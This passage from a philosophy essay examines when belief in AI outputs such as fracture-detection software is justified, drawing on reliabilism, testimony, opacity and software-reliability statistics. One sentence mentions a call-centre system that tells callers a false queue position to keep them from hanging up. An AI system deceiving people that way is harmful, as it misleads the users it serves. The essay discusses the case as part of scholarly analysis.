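With independent knowledge of the subject, however, a function can be good evidence. People distrust the husky classifier for relying on snow because they know that wolves and huskies can both stand in it. If an inspector finds that fracture software responds to gaps in the outer layer of bone, her knowledge of anatomy gives her some reason to trust it. Durán allows in a footnote that an explanation in terms of features known to experts could in principle provide grounds for belief. He objects to using functions alone, and he is right about that, though "circular"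 is the wrong word for the fault. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) take a milder line in a later paper, *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Responding to the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who stresses the importance of a system's internal properties, they accept access to those properties as one contributor, often an optional one, to the case for reliability.

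### Why an indicator counts

Durán says that indicators have a "reliability-conferring property" but declines to discuss its nature. His example is the microscope, which people trust because its makers used the laws of optics, trained observers operate it, and a scientific community can accept or reject what they report. The example makes it plausible that these factors matter, but it does not explain how anyone knows that a particular practice makes an algorithm more likely to be right.

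The chapter defines reliability by how often outputs are true, but its conclusion describes a reliable algorithm as one that people specify, code, use and maintain with suitable indicators. If the second description were the definition, a carefully built program that was usually wrong would count as reliable. Ferrario and colleagues avoid this by treating indicators as "defeasible evidence" of reliability, which later findings can outweigh. But then each indicator needs some reason to think that systems with it are right more often than systems without it.

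The obvious source of such a reason is past outputs found to be correct, and one of Durán's indicators, the "history of (un)successful implementations", explicitly relies on them. His idea is that visibly successful practices tend to survive while others die out. His examples of success include high accuracy and a low margin of error, which people normally measure by checking outputs. He also includes ease of implementation, but this is not evidence that a method's outputs are true, since developers may keep using a method just because it is easy to implement. Also, people can see that a practice is successful only if someone has looked for its failures.

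As with the designers' past successes, it matters which system produced the outputs. BenevolentAI explores its graph with best-first search, which follows the most promising path first. If programmers learned the merits of this method from other problems, its record on those problems is independent evidence in BenevolentAI's favour. But Durán says that the method has proved extremely effective at finding suitable drugs in BenevolentAI's own graph. That success adds nothing to the evidence from the system's own suggestions.

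A history borrowed from other systems avoids the circle but may not fit the new task. Wu and Zhang used a convolutional network, a type with an excellent record of classifying images, but much of that record came from tasks such as recognising cats, where the answer is visible in the picture. Extending that record to criminality requires a reason to think that faces carry the relevant information. Fracture detection has such a reason, because a break changes how X-rays pass through the bone, and people learned this from physics and anatomy without consulting fracture software. Durán's second type of indicator is therefore the most useful for avoiding the circle, because it can draw on knowledge that does not depend on the outputs in question.

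Ferrario and colleagues propose "complementarity" as an indicator of reliability, based entirely on past outputs. A clinician and a program achieve it on a set of cases if together they make less error than either would alone. The BoneView figures do not establish complementarity, because they compare emergency physicians with and without the software, and the software alone might have done better than the physicians using it. Nobody can calculate complementarity without knowing the correct answers, so it is unavailable at the moment of decision. Ferrario and colleagues call it "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that past gains support the claim that the team is reliable but do not make the team reliable. It is a respectable indicator, but a hospital that already has this evidence from outputs has less need of an argument from design.

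A different kind of circularity can arise from how the terms are defined. Ferrario's *Through the Sands of Time* considers an earlier application of computational reliabilism to medical AI, on which people may believe that a system's predictions are trustworthy because the system is reliable. But that version describes reliability as a tendency to produce trustworthy predictions, so it explains reliability and trustworthiness in terms of each other. Durán's chapter mostly avoids this objection by defining reliability in terms of true outputs, since whether a bone is broken, for example, doesn't depend on what anyone trusts. Some circularity remains because he also allows that believing an output may amount to taking it to have scientific value or to deserve epistemic trust.

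Ferrario instead distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, which developers measure during design, from the trustworthiness users perceive. On his account, a user's degree of confidence is justified if she formed it by a process that usually makes perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. This makes the theory more precise, but he accepts that a system's actual trustworthiness is generally unknown once it is in use, so somebody must still measure it to find out whether the users' process works.

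### Which process, and over which cases

The generality problem, raised earlier about Roxanne's reasoning, also applies to AI outputs. When the nurse practitioner believes the software, we can describe her as believing a computer, believing this product, or believing this product about an adult's wrist on a Saturday night. Each of these ways of forming beliefs may produce true ones at a different rate.

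Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, examines how existing solutions apply to AI. Most classify a process by what happens in the believer's mind or by the evidence she uses. A user who accepts whatever appears on the screen does the same thing every time, so these solutions put all the beliefs she forms this way under one broad type. James Beebe's solution would divide the type by every factor that makes a statistical difference to whether the outputs are true. Buijsman agrees with critics who say that this division continues until one type contains only true outputs and another only false ones. Belief in every true output would then be justified, and the theory would add nothing useful.

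He prefers to keep the type broad and limit the cases that count towards its reliability. Some limit is necessary, because almost no image classifier is reliable over all possible inputs, most of which are meaningless static. Classifiers can also fail on realistic pictures. Alcorn and colleagues (2019) rotated images of vehicles and found that a network misclassified 97% of the possible poses, taking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Yet people seem able to form justified beliefs from such systems in ordinary conditions.

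Buijsman concludes that the range of cases used to judge reliability must have a reasonable minimum size and be chosen independently of the system's results. Otherwise, someone who multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them could restrict the range to 2 × 2, the only case where this works, and his method would count as perfectly reliable.

His own proposal is to count cases whose inputs are plausibly similar to the actual input and whose outputs have, or should have, similar content. One program that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst. On his account, a user could be justified in believing its output about a white man but not about someone from the other group. For Wu and Zhang's network in the imaginary city, the rule about content would exclude the many easy "non-criminal" cases and count the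 5,900 people labelled "criminal" and the 50 whom the network missed. The network is right about 950 of these 5,950 people, again about 16%.

Buijsman does not specify how similar the inputs must be, and he admits that he has yet to explain when reliability is more than an accident. A hospital can partly address the first gap by describing its patients and scanners before seeing any test results. The description needs care, because a system that suits one place may not suit another. Durán mentions Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnoses, although this does not show whether the system or the clinicians were right.

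The belief-forming process also includes the user. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, describe a robot that displays "door, 100%" when its software recognises a door. An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore lead one person to form a belief reliably and another to form one unreliably. Durán accepts in a note to his other 2025 paper that the process is broader than the algorithm and includes the setting in which it is used, but Schmidt and Blatt object that he does not work out the consequences. One consequence is that inspecting fracture software cannot by itself show that clinicians who use it will form reliable beliefs.

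### Rare but serious errors

Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 lecture that a high proportion of correct outputs is not enough for reliability. A single error may be so egregious that people should stop regarding the algorithm as reliable, even if it barely changes the proportion. Durán illustrates the point with a program that identifies suspects by their faces and has an excellent record until it names an innocent person. DNA evidence may expose the mistake, but in a case without DNA the program's output may carry far more weight.

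Durán's reply depends on the cause of the error. If a random fault caused it, the user was unlucky and may keep her opinion of the algorithm. To find out, she can run the program again under similar conditions. If the same serious error recurs, it is probably systematic. This test is of limited use for trained networks. A network with fixed weights will normally give the same output for the same image, so almost all of its mistakes will recur. A reviewer of Durán's paper also pointed out that some systems, such as the Ariane 5 rocket, cannot be run again at all.

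Durán traces systematic errors to faults in the indicators. An indicator may hold only in certain conditions. For example, developers may have tested a face-recognition program on uncovered faces, and then people start wearing masks. Users should then suspend their trust until people stop wearing masks or the developers adapt the program. An indicator may also be the wrong one, like accuracy in Wu and Zhang's case, and users must give it up once a better one is available. Or nobody may have thought of the indicator that was needed. NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a patient called Kathryn because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. In such cases, Durán proposes scrutiny by the relevant community, which may override the other indicators. Here, doctors would have checked Kathryn's medical history.

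These rules are sensible advice for responding to an error, but they don't settle whether an error's severity affects reliability itself. One can object to Humphreys by separating how often a system is wrong from how much harm its mistakes do. Two programs that each err once in 10,000 cases are equally reliable, even if one recommends films and the other identifies murderers. A court should demand a lower error rate than a cinema does because mistakes in court do more harm, but that harm doesn't make the court's program less reliable.

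Humphreys is right, though, that one error can justify a large change of opinion. Kathryn's case showed that NarxCare could misjudge anyone whose pets took similar drugs. A doctor who learns this should lower her estimate of NarxCare's reliability much more than one wrong score in a long record would normally justify. The error is informative because its cause is general, so a trivial error with an equally general cause would be just as informative.

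### Reasons that users can give

Schmidt and Blatt think that a theory meant to guide responsible people must also require them to have reasons. They find this requirement in the 2018 version of computational reliabilism, by Durán and Nico Formanek. It formally defines a belief as justified if a reliable computational process produces it, but Durán and Formanek also expected people to explain why the process is reliable. They listed four sources for this explanation: verification and validation, robustness analysis, the history of implementations, and expert knowledge. Schmidt and Blatt therefore call the theory a hybrid. Reliability is external to the believer, but nobody can observe it from outside, so a person deciding whether to trust a system must rely on reasons she can access.

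A strict externalist will reply, as in Norman's case, that a belief can be justified even if the believer cannot defend it. But this does not help with Schmidt and Blatt's question, which is what people should do before they know whether a system is reliable.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the standard rises with the stakes, requiring both a higher rate of true beliefs and more thorough reasons. In a well-known example, a man drives past his bank on Friday because he remembers it opens on Saturdays. Most people would say he knows the bank will be open if a late deposit would cost him a small fine, but if it would be disastrous, they may say he doesn't know and should check the opening hours. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that some philosophers deny that stakes affect knowledge. Those philosophers can still say that he needs better evidence before he acts when the stakes are high, so the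 practical advice for a hospital is the same.

Most users cannot gather such evidence themselves. Schmidt and Blatt's main case is KIARA, a project to develop a robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. A police officer may use the robot's automatic radiation map to explore a suspected bomb laboratory. She needs to know that the map is designed for radiation from solid objects and may mislead her in a contaminated room. Hundreds of developers may have written parts of the software, and she has no way to assess their work.

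Schmidt and Blatt would give this task to certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards. Developers would give them a "construction model" that lists the system's main parts, how they interact, what problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. Schmidt and Blatt think that people in liberal democracies are usually justified in trusting certifiers, because public scrutiny can expose misconduct. The officer could then state a reason, but it would be the certifier's testimony, and its strength would depend on what the certifier did. If the certifier compared the robot's map with radiation sources in known positions, she has second-hand output evidence. If it examined the construction model, she has design evidence. If it only repeated the manufacturer's accuracy figures, she has little more than the manufacturer's claim.

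## Whether AI outputs are readings, expert judgments or testimony

The police officer had a certifier's word that the robot's radiation map was good, but the map came from software. What she needs to know about that software depends on what kind of source it is. If the map is like a dial reading, she needs to know that the device responds to radiation. If it is more like an expert's judgment, she needs to know that good reasons support it. If she is really taking the developers' word, she needs to know about the developers.

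Duede concludes that the familiar reasons for relying on instruments or colleagues don't apply to deep learning, the method of training neural networks with many layers. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on such networks, but thinks their justification must take a new form.

### Why a good test score is not enough

The most obvious reason to rely on a network is that it has usually been right before, which Duede calls a "brute inductive" reason. This reason is little help when applied to deep learning as a whole, because nobody has records of all the failed attempts to train a network, and those failures would reveal little about a particular network that works. Developers instead test each network on cases they kept out of its training. A network that does well on a large set of such cases has an excellent track record.

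That record supports predictions about new cases only if those cases resemble the test cases in the ways that matter. Duede gives two reasons for doubt. First, he cites D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who showed that training can produce many networks with equally good scores that then behave differently in practice. Developers can't use the score to choose between them. Second, in many fields unusual cases are so varied that a test can include only some of them. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have something odd about their wrists, such as an old metal pin, and there are 1,000 equally common kinds of oddity. A test on 10,000 X-rays will include about 200 odd wrists, covering roughly 180 of the 1,000 kinds. More than four in five of the odd wrists the clinic sees later will be of a kind the test didn't include.

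The test would still give a good estimate of the network's overall accuracy at that clinic. Duede's argument is therefore strongest when someone applies a score to an unusual case or a new setting, and weaker for ordinary patients at the clinic that ran the test. But he concludes that, in general, scientists cannot rely on the score alone and must look for some further reason to trust the process behind it.

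### Instruments, simulations and experts

A Geiger counter contains a tube of inert gas with an electric field across it. When radiation enters the tube, it frees an electron, which frees others, and the cascade produces a charge that the device can measure. As long as the voltage is high enough, this happens by physical necessity. Duede says people are justified in relying on such instruments because they have good reason to think a continuous physical process connects the device to the world. They don't have to understand the process. Seventeenth-century astronomers did not know how their lenses magnified, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

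Duede denies that a trained network is an instrument of this kind. The network runs on a physical computer, but it is a mathematical function, and a person could in principle calculate its outputs by hand. No law of physics guarantees that it will output "fracture" when a wrist is broken.

This step is questionable. Fracture software does have a causal connection to the wrist, because bone absorbs X-rays, a detector records what gets through, and the network receives the result as numbers. A digital thermometer also uses a formula to convert a voltage into a temperature, and it is still an instrument. However, engineers know what the thermometer responds to and that its readings change smoothly, so tests at a few temperatures show how it will behave at those in between. A network's output depends on some feature of the image, but its developers may not know which one, and success on two X-rays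 does not guarantee success on a third that people would consider similar. Duede is right that this knowledge is missing for networks, but the fact that a network is a mathematical function does not explain why.

Duede next considers computer simulations. Scientists cannot solve the equations for a double pendulum exactly, so a program calculates its motion approximately. Nobody can check every calculation, which is why Humphreys called such processes opaque. Duede thinks scientists can still justifiably rely on the program because they know the equations, the method of approximation and the conditions under which it works. Nobody could justifiably rely on a program that guessed the pendulum's position at random, because nobody would be in a position to know whether a guess was correct.

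Developers know what arithmetic a trained network performs and how to program it, as they do with a simulation. But they don't know what general principles this arithmetic carries out, or when those principles hold. Duede draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who separates knowing how a program ran on a particular occasion from knowing the high-level rules it follows and how the code implements them. Scientists would need all of this knowledge to rely on a network as they rely on a simulation.

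By contrast, people trust experts because experts have evidence for what they claim. Suppose a mathematician tells a physicist that a theorem is true. The physicist cannot follow the proof, but she knows that the mathematician has a good reputation and that other mathematicians reviewed the work. These are reasons to think that a good proof exists, but they would be worthless if nobody had ever checked a proof. Duede quotes the philosopher John Hardwig: "The chain of appeals to authority must end somewhere." Duede grants, for the sake of argument, that a network might have reasons for its outputs. But nobody can evaluate those reasons, so the developers' reputation cannot justify trust in the outputs the way the mathematician's reputation justifies trust in the theorem.

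### What later interpretability research changes

Several of these steps depend on how well people can interpret a network. The methods Duede discussed in 2022 are mostly "local", meaning that they show how a network responds to small changes in one input. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an X-ray that most affect the output. Duede objects that such a map does not reveal the network's general rules, and that nobody has established when these maps are reliable. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) had found that some kinds of map looked much the same after they scrambled the network's weights. Such a map fails the first part of the independence test, because it would look similar whether or not the network had learned anything.

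Duede also saw no good reason to believe that trained networks contain general rules people could understand. Later research has weakened this claim. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network added numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to zero after 112. The network represented numbers as rotations around a circle and combined the rotations. Someone who knows this can explain why the network is right about sums that nobody has tested, much as a scientist can for a simulation.

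Addition is very different from reading X-rays. It has an exact definition, and a network can learn it in a form that mathematicians recognise, whereas a rule for detecting fractures would need support from anatomy and from experience with patients. Still, Duede's comparison with simulations now seems to describe the present state of knowledge about most large networks, not a permanent fact about trained networks. He accepts that if people could interpret a network's rules, they could assess it as they assess other instruments of that type. The new form of justification he proposes may therefore be needed only until they can. His point about test scores is unaffected, because it concerns what people can infer from a score when nobody knows how the network works.

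### Relying on a thermometer and relying on a speaker

Duede argues that what justifies relying on an instrument differs from what justifies relying on an expert. According to Freiman and Miller (2020) in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Ernest Sosa (2006) thinks the difference matters little for knowledge. Someone can learn where they are from a GPS device without knowing how it works, because its outputs reliably match the truth. Sosa says the same of what people learn from each other. On this view, it makes no difference whether we call an AI output a reading or testimony, provided the source is reliable.

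Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, so testimony in general is not reliable. Sosa could answer that we learn only from reliable speakers, just as we learn only from gauges that work. Their more useful objection here is that Sosa treats an instrument's reliability as a plain fact about it, when instruments are reliable only because people design, calibrate and maintain them properly.

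Their example is the atomic clock. The official second is 9,192,631,770 periods of a certain radiation from a caesium atom, under ideal conditions that no actual clock can meet. Real clocks tick at slightly different rates, so the International Bureau of Weights and Measures takes a weighted average and recalibrates any clock that drifts too far. This process is not bootstrapping, even without a perfect clock for comparison, because each clock could disagree with the others. The bureau also adjusts the weights, partly so that no single clock dominates the average. If one did, the bureau would largely be checking that clock against itself, just as the fracture study partly checked the AI against itself by including the AI results in its reference standard.

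Sanford Goldberg thinks that people depend on speakers in a way they don't depend on instruments. Suppose Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer reads 38.2°C. According to Goldberg, Sam's belief is only as good as his own grounds for relying on the thermometer, such as its track record or his reasons for trusting the company that made it. But if Penny tells him that the clinic is open, her careless thinking can make his belief less justified even if he has done nothing wrong. Goldberg later accepted that the standards instrument makers follow give users legitimate expectations. However, the makers of Sam's thermometer vouched only for the thermometer in general. Penny personally assured Sam that the clinic was open, whereas nobody assured him that his daughter's temperature was 38.2°C.

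Freiman and Miller reply that human speakers don't always vouch for the content of what they say. They imagine a policeman on patrol who wants to know how his wife Betty is. A paperboy passes the question on through two neighbours, and the answer, "She's fine," comes back the same way. The paperboy takes responsibility only for repeating the message accurately, yet the policeman has learned about Betty from testimony.

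The example shows that Goldberg has not cleanly separated people from instruments, but it is a poor model for fracture software. Betty knows how she feels, and the others relay what she knows. An automated airport announcement can work the same way, because somebody assigned the gate. When fracture software marks a wrist, it is not relaying the finding of someone who has looked at that wrist, so the nurse practitioner needs some reason to trust the process that produced the mark.

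Whether software can testify depends partly on how strictly one defines testimony. Freiman and Miller call a machine's output "quasi-testimony" if it is in language, the machine's makers designed it to seem sufficiently like human testimony, and it conforms to a standard like the one that would apply to a human speaker in the same situation. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler would also require that the machine be capable of insincerity. Some machines arguably are, such as a call centre's system that tells callers a false place in the queue to stop them from hanging up. Freiman and Miller reject this requirement because it would exclude a computer's announcement of a flight but include the same words from an employee.

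Fracture software could draw a box around the bone or print the sentence "There is a fracture here." Only the sentence could be quasi-testimony, but the nurse practitioner would need the same evidence before relying on either. The wording matters mainly because of its effect on users. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, cite research in which people took fluent, confident text as a sign of credibility even when fluency and confidence did not indicate accuracy. They think users should be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer, and that a system should make the limits of its competence clear. Both would help people notice bad answers. However, a system's statement about its limits is also an output, so a user who accepts it unchecked is relying on self-verification.

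### Taking the designers' word

The designers of software can testify even if the software cannot. Koskinen describes a common view that someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers and builders, not the bridge. Freiman and Miller suggest that the thinking of an instrument's makers might directly justify its users' beliefs, much as a speaker's thinking can justify a hearer's beliefs. On this view, the nurse practitioner who uses the fracture software is relying on the people who made it.

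The makers can vouch for a general claim, for example that about 90% of the software's marks on X-rays of adult wrists are correct. They cannot tell her that this wrist is broken, because they have never seen it. She must work that out herself. The software has marked this wrist, most of its marks are correct, and she knows of nothing unusual about the case, so the wrist is probably broken.

For this to be a good argument, the makers must be honest and know what they are talking about. They know which X-rays they used and how they trained the network, but nobody learns how often a system is right just by building it, so somebody has to check. When designers vouch for a system's reliability, therefore, they often offer second-hand output evidence, even though it may sound like design evidence. Their description of how they trained the system is second-hand design evidence, and it supports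 a conclusion about reliability only if there are independent grounds for thinking that systems built this way are usually right.

A reductionist will ask what reasons the nurse practitioner has, apart from testimony, to believe the makers. Her hospital may have checked the makers' accuracy claims for earlier products against later CT scans. If those claims were about right, she has some reason to believe the makers now, and that reason does not presuppose that the new product is reliable. Her reasoning becomes circular if she believes the makers only because the new product seems to work, and thinks it works only because she has accepted its marks. Reductionism can therefore avoid the circle, but only if someone checks the makers' claims independently. The nurse practitioner is unlikely to have done this herself, so a strict reductionist may conclude that she is not yet justified in believing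 them.

On a non-reductionist view, the nurse practitioner can trust the makers by default. She needs no prior belief about their reliability, so her reasoning is not circular. Alston took a similar view of eyesight. But the makers are selling a product, which may be reason enough for her to look further. Default trust also doesn't improve the makers' own evidence. If they tested the software against a standard taken entirely from its own outputs, they don't know that it is reliable, even if they sincerely say it is. The nurse practitioner might be blameless and still be relying on something like Roxanne's log, kept by someone else.

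Speakers can pass on knowledge they lack, as in Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher who accurately teaches the theory of evolution without believing it. Her pupils can learn from her, but only because biologists have good evidence for what she says. A sales representative who doubts the fracture software could likewise pass on a sound result from a study. If no such study exists, trusting the representative by default cannot make up for the missing evidence. A non-reductionist user can leave the independent evidence to others, but she will not know that the software is reliable unless somebody has that evidence.

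### Who can answer for an opaque output

Koskinen thinks the comparison with bridges fails for AI. Scientists work in teams where nobody can check everything, so they have to trust one another. In her sense, trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, and only someone who can take responsibility can betray it. Scientists can use an instrument they don't understand as long as somebody they trust understands it and takes responsibility for it. She argues that no such person exists for a trained network, because even its developers don't fully understand it.

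She illustrates the problem with an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues (2018), who designed a small, brightly coloured patch that people could print and put in a scene. Image classifiers labelled the scene "toaster", whatever else was in it. The patch worked on several types of classifier, but the reason is not entirely clear. It is hard to see how the developers could have given an informed assurance beforehand that nothing of this kind would happen.

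Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen expects too much when she requires a responsible person to fully understand everything relevant in the system's computations. He thinks it is enough that people can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable. He points out that the parents of a three-year-old are responsible for damage the child causes, even though they cannot fully explain the child's behavior. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required such understanding, no researcher could take responsibility for her own findings.

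The example of the child confuses two kinds of responsibility. A parent may have to pay for a window her son broke, but this doesn't mean that she can vouch for what he says. Similarly, a company might owe compensation for a fracture its software missed, even if nobody had good reason to believe the software. Peters's point about researchers is better, though Koskinen had anticipated it. She argues that scientists must justify their claims publicly, in a way that doesn't depend on what went on in their heads. Peters answers that researchers often rationalise their conclusions afterwards, and that software can generate similar explanations for a network's outputs.

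The explanation's value depends on whether other people can check it. If a radiologist says that the outer layer of bone is interrupted at a certain point, a colleague can look at that point on the X-ray. The colleague can do the same if software generates the explanation, even if the network reached its output in some other way. He then no longer relies on the network's reliability, because he has seen the evidence. Without reasons that can be checked, a doctor may be in a worse position than the system's accuracy suggests. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that using AI undermines doctors' knowledge in high-stakes contexts, even though medical AI systems are often very accurate.

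Peters also recommends replacing opaque networks with simpler, understandable models, since these often perform just as well. He relies on the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose claim concerns structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. The pixels of an X-ray are not naturally meaningful in this way, so the advice may not help with fracture detection. His weaker idea of responsibility is more widely useful, but it requires that developers can make their system reliable. They can use their records to show that they followed accepted procedures, but they will usually have to test the system's outputs to show that it is reliable.

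AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, challenges Koskinen more directly. *Of opaque oracles* presents it as a case in which scientists can properly rely on a system that nobody fully understands. The article argues that convincing empirical tests must have established the system's reliability for a given context, and that the researchers who ran the tests must deserve trust. In 2020 AlphaFold2 took part in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have not yet published. The results pass both parts of the independence test, because the predictions could have turned out badly and the laboratories did not need AlphaFold2 to measure the proteins.

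This seems a good answer to Koskinen's claim that somebody must understand the system, since the testers need to understand only the test. It gives less support to the argument from design. Biologists who trust AlphaFold2 because of these results are relying on evidence about its outputs, and they would have the same evidence if they knew nothing about how DeepMind built it.

The results also cover only a small share of the predictions people use. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, observes that most of AlphaFold's predictions remain untested. Researchers use them in further modelling, for example to look for new drugs, and do experiments only much later. She argues that three claims cannot all be true: AlphaFold produces scientific knowledge; predictions alone are not scientific knowledge unless they can be derived from established principles; and scientific knowledge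 cannot be strongly opaque. She rejects the third. A biologist with an unusual protein still needs a reason to think that the test results apply to it, which is the difficulty Duede raised about test scores.

### Judging a system by its function

Koskinen denies that anyone can trust software in the full sense. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that software can be trustworthy even though it has no goodwill. On their account, something is trustworthy at a task if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations to do that task. An artefact's obligations come from its function, much as a heart ought to pump blood even though it has no mind.

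In *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), Fei Song defends the importance of goodwill but looks for it in the people around the system. On Song's view, the technology must be reliable and the people must be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object in *Trustworthy AI* (2024) that a network of well-meaning people can still treat some groups unjustly.

Simion and Kelp distinguish an artefact's design function, which comes from what its designers intended, from its etiological function, which comes from a history of success. Knives have the etiological function of cutting because earlier knives cut things, which benefited people and helps explain why knives still exist. In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi takes Simion and Kelp to hold that either kind of function gives an AI an obligation. According to Carter's *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (2023), they think the etiological function generally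 takes priority when the two conflict.

Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection program with a design flaw that prevents it from recognising even the simplest tumours. If the design alone set the standard, this program would be as trustworthy as one that finds those tumours, because it does exactly what it was designed to do. They use the case against an account that bases a system's commitments on its design plan, but it also shows more generally why meeting a specification can give little reason to trust a system.

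A hospital can learn a product's design function from its documentation without checking any outputs. This avoids circularity, but the hospital learns only what the makers were trying to achieve. To know that fracture software has the etiological function of detecting fractures, someone must know that earlier versions or similar products succeeded in detecting them. This need not be circular, because a new product can inherit its function from older ones whose marks people compared with CT scans. It would be circular if the only evidence of past success were the new product's own unchecked outputs.

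A system's past success may also have had little to do with truth. Carter's example is YouTube's recommender system, which was optimised to keep people watching. It has succeeded, which is why YouTube still uses it, but it has also promoted conspiracy theories. Carter thinks that Simion and Kelp's account would wrongly make it highly trustworthy. They reply that it is trustworthy only at keeping people watching. This is a reasonable answer, but a user who wants the truth must then first establish that giving true answers is the system's function. Carter wrote in 2023 that ChatGPT's makers had optimised it for fluent conversation, even at the expense of accuracy. If that was right, ChatGPT could have fulfilled its function perfectly while giving false answers. Similarly, hospitals may have kept buying a fracture product because it rarely misses a break, although many of its marks are false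 alarms. The nurse practitioner would then have good reason to look again at any wrist it marks, but much less reason to believe that the wrist is broken.

Kelp and Simion add that an artefact has to fulfil its function only when it is working normally in normal conditions. A GPS device that nobody installs in a car has not failed to do what it should. For a design function, the makers can state the normal conditions in advance, for instance by limiting a product to adults. For an etiological function, the normal conditions are those in which earlier systems succeeded, so a hospital needs to know where those successes took place. Either way, the hospital must still find out whether the product has a strong disposition to do its job under those conditions. A statement of intended use does not show this, and a history of success shows it only if someone checked the outputs and the new product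 is sufficiently like the old ones.

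## What performance shows about a system and its designers

Suppose a hospital does check the software's outputs. It collects 300 X-rays of badly displaced wrist fractures, which nobody should miss, and the software marks every one. The hospital still cannot conclude that the software never misses such a fracture. If the true failure rate were 1%, the software would still have about a 5% chance of marking all 300 (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

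By the same reasoning, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. This is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who claimed series of operations without a death or even a complication. The trials must be independent. If the 300 X-rays came from only 30 patients, with ten nearly identical images of each, the hospital would have had closer to 30 independent trials, and the bound would be about 10%.

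To predict what the software will do next, the hospital also needs a view of which failure rates were likely before the test. Suppose it treated every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n successes in a row, the probability of m more is:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability that the software will mark the next displaced fracture is therefore 301/302, but the probability that it will mark the next 300 without a miss is 301/601, or just over one half. A longer clean run would still give only about even odds of another of the same length.

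These odds depend on the starting assumption. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, gives more weight to very low and very high failure rates and puts the probability of another clean run at about 71%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use whatever real information one has. It also warns that relying on the upper bound for caution may backfire in later decisions. For example, the hospital might compare the software with an older product that misses 0.5% of displaced fractures. The upper bound for the new software is 1%, so a cautious hospital would keep the old product, even though the new software's expected failure rate on the uniform prior is only about 0.33%.

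### Testing for very rare failures

Engineers met the limits of testing long before anyone used AI to read X-rays. Regulators wanted a critical aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours of flight. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That estimate covers only one critical system per aircraft, and each aircraft has many.

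Their analysis uses hours instead of trials, but the result is the same. If software has run for t hours without failing and the observer started with no opinion about it, there is an even chance that it will run for another t hours. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of testing without failure, about 114,000 years, to give the software an even chance of running for another billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers who ran one copy would wait an average of more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

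Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired version.

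Anyone who wants to be confident of very high reliability must start with a strong belief in it. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand, must essentially believe in that reliability before the test begins. The natural source of this belief is design evidence, such as the record of the company that built the system. But if a company has succeeded with all n of its previous systems, and the observer had no earlier opinion of its methods, the probability that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new system still has about an 8% chance of falling short.

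Even this estimate is generous. "Success" here means that a system achieved very high reliability, and the company could not have established that by testing its past systems, just as it cannot for the current one. It would have to wait for many copies to run for years. Littlewood and Strigini noted that most software development methods had little quantitative evidence of success in this sense. They also considered an observer who has both a good company record and a long test without failures. She should be more confident than with either alone, but not dramatically more.

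Because output evidence was unobtainable, aviation authorities relied on design evidence, certifying software using guidelines on good practice and documentation, without a number for its failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance required, and preferred to avoid the need for such reliable software. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to provide any further protection. A radiologist's later report on each wrist serves a similar purpose, though it may arrive too late.

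Fracture software needs much less testing than this for most purposes. If a hospital tests it on 400 known fractures and it finds 90% of them, the hospital can estimate the true detection rate to within about three percentage points, provided that the sample resembles its patients. The statistical limits matter when the hospital wants to rule out a rare but terrible error, or when a system makes so many decisions that even a tiny failure rate causes serious harm.

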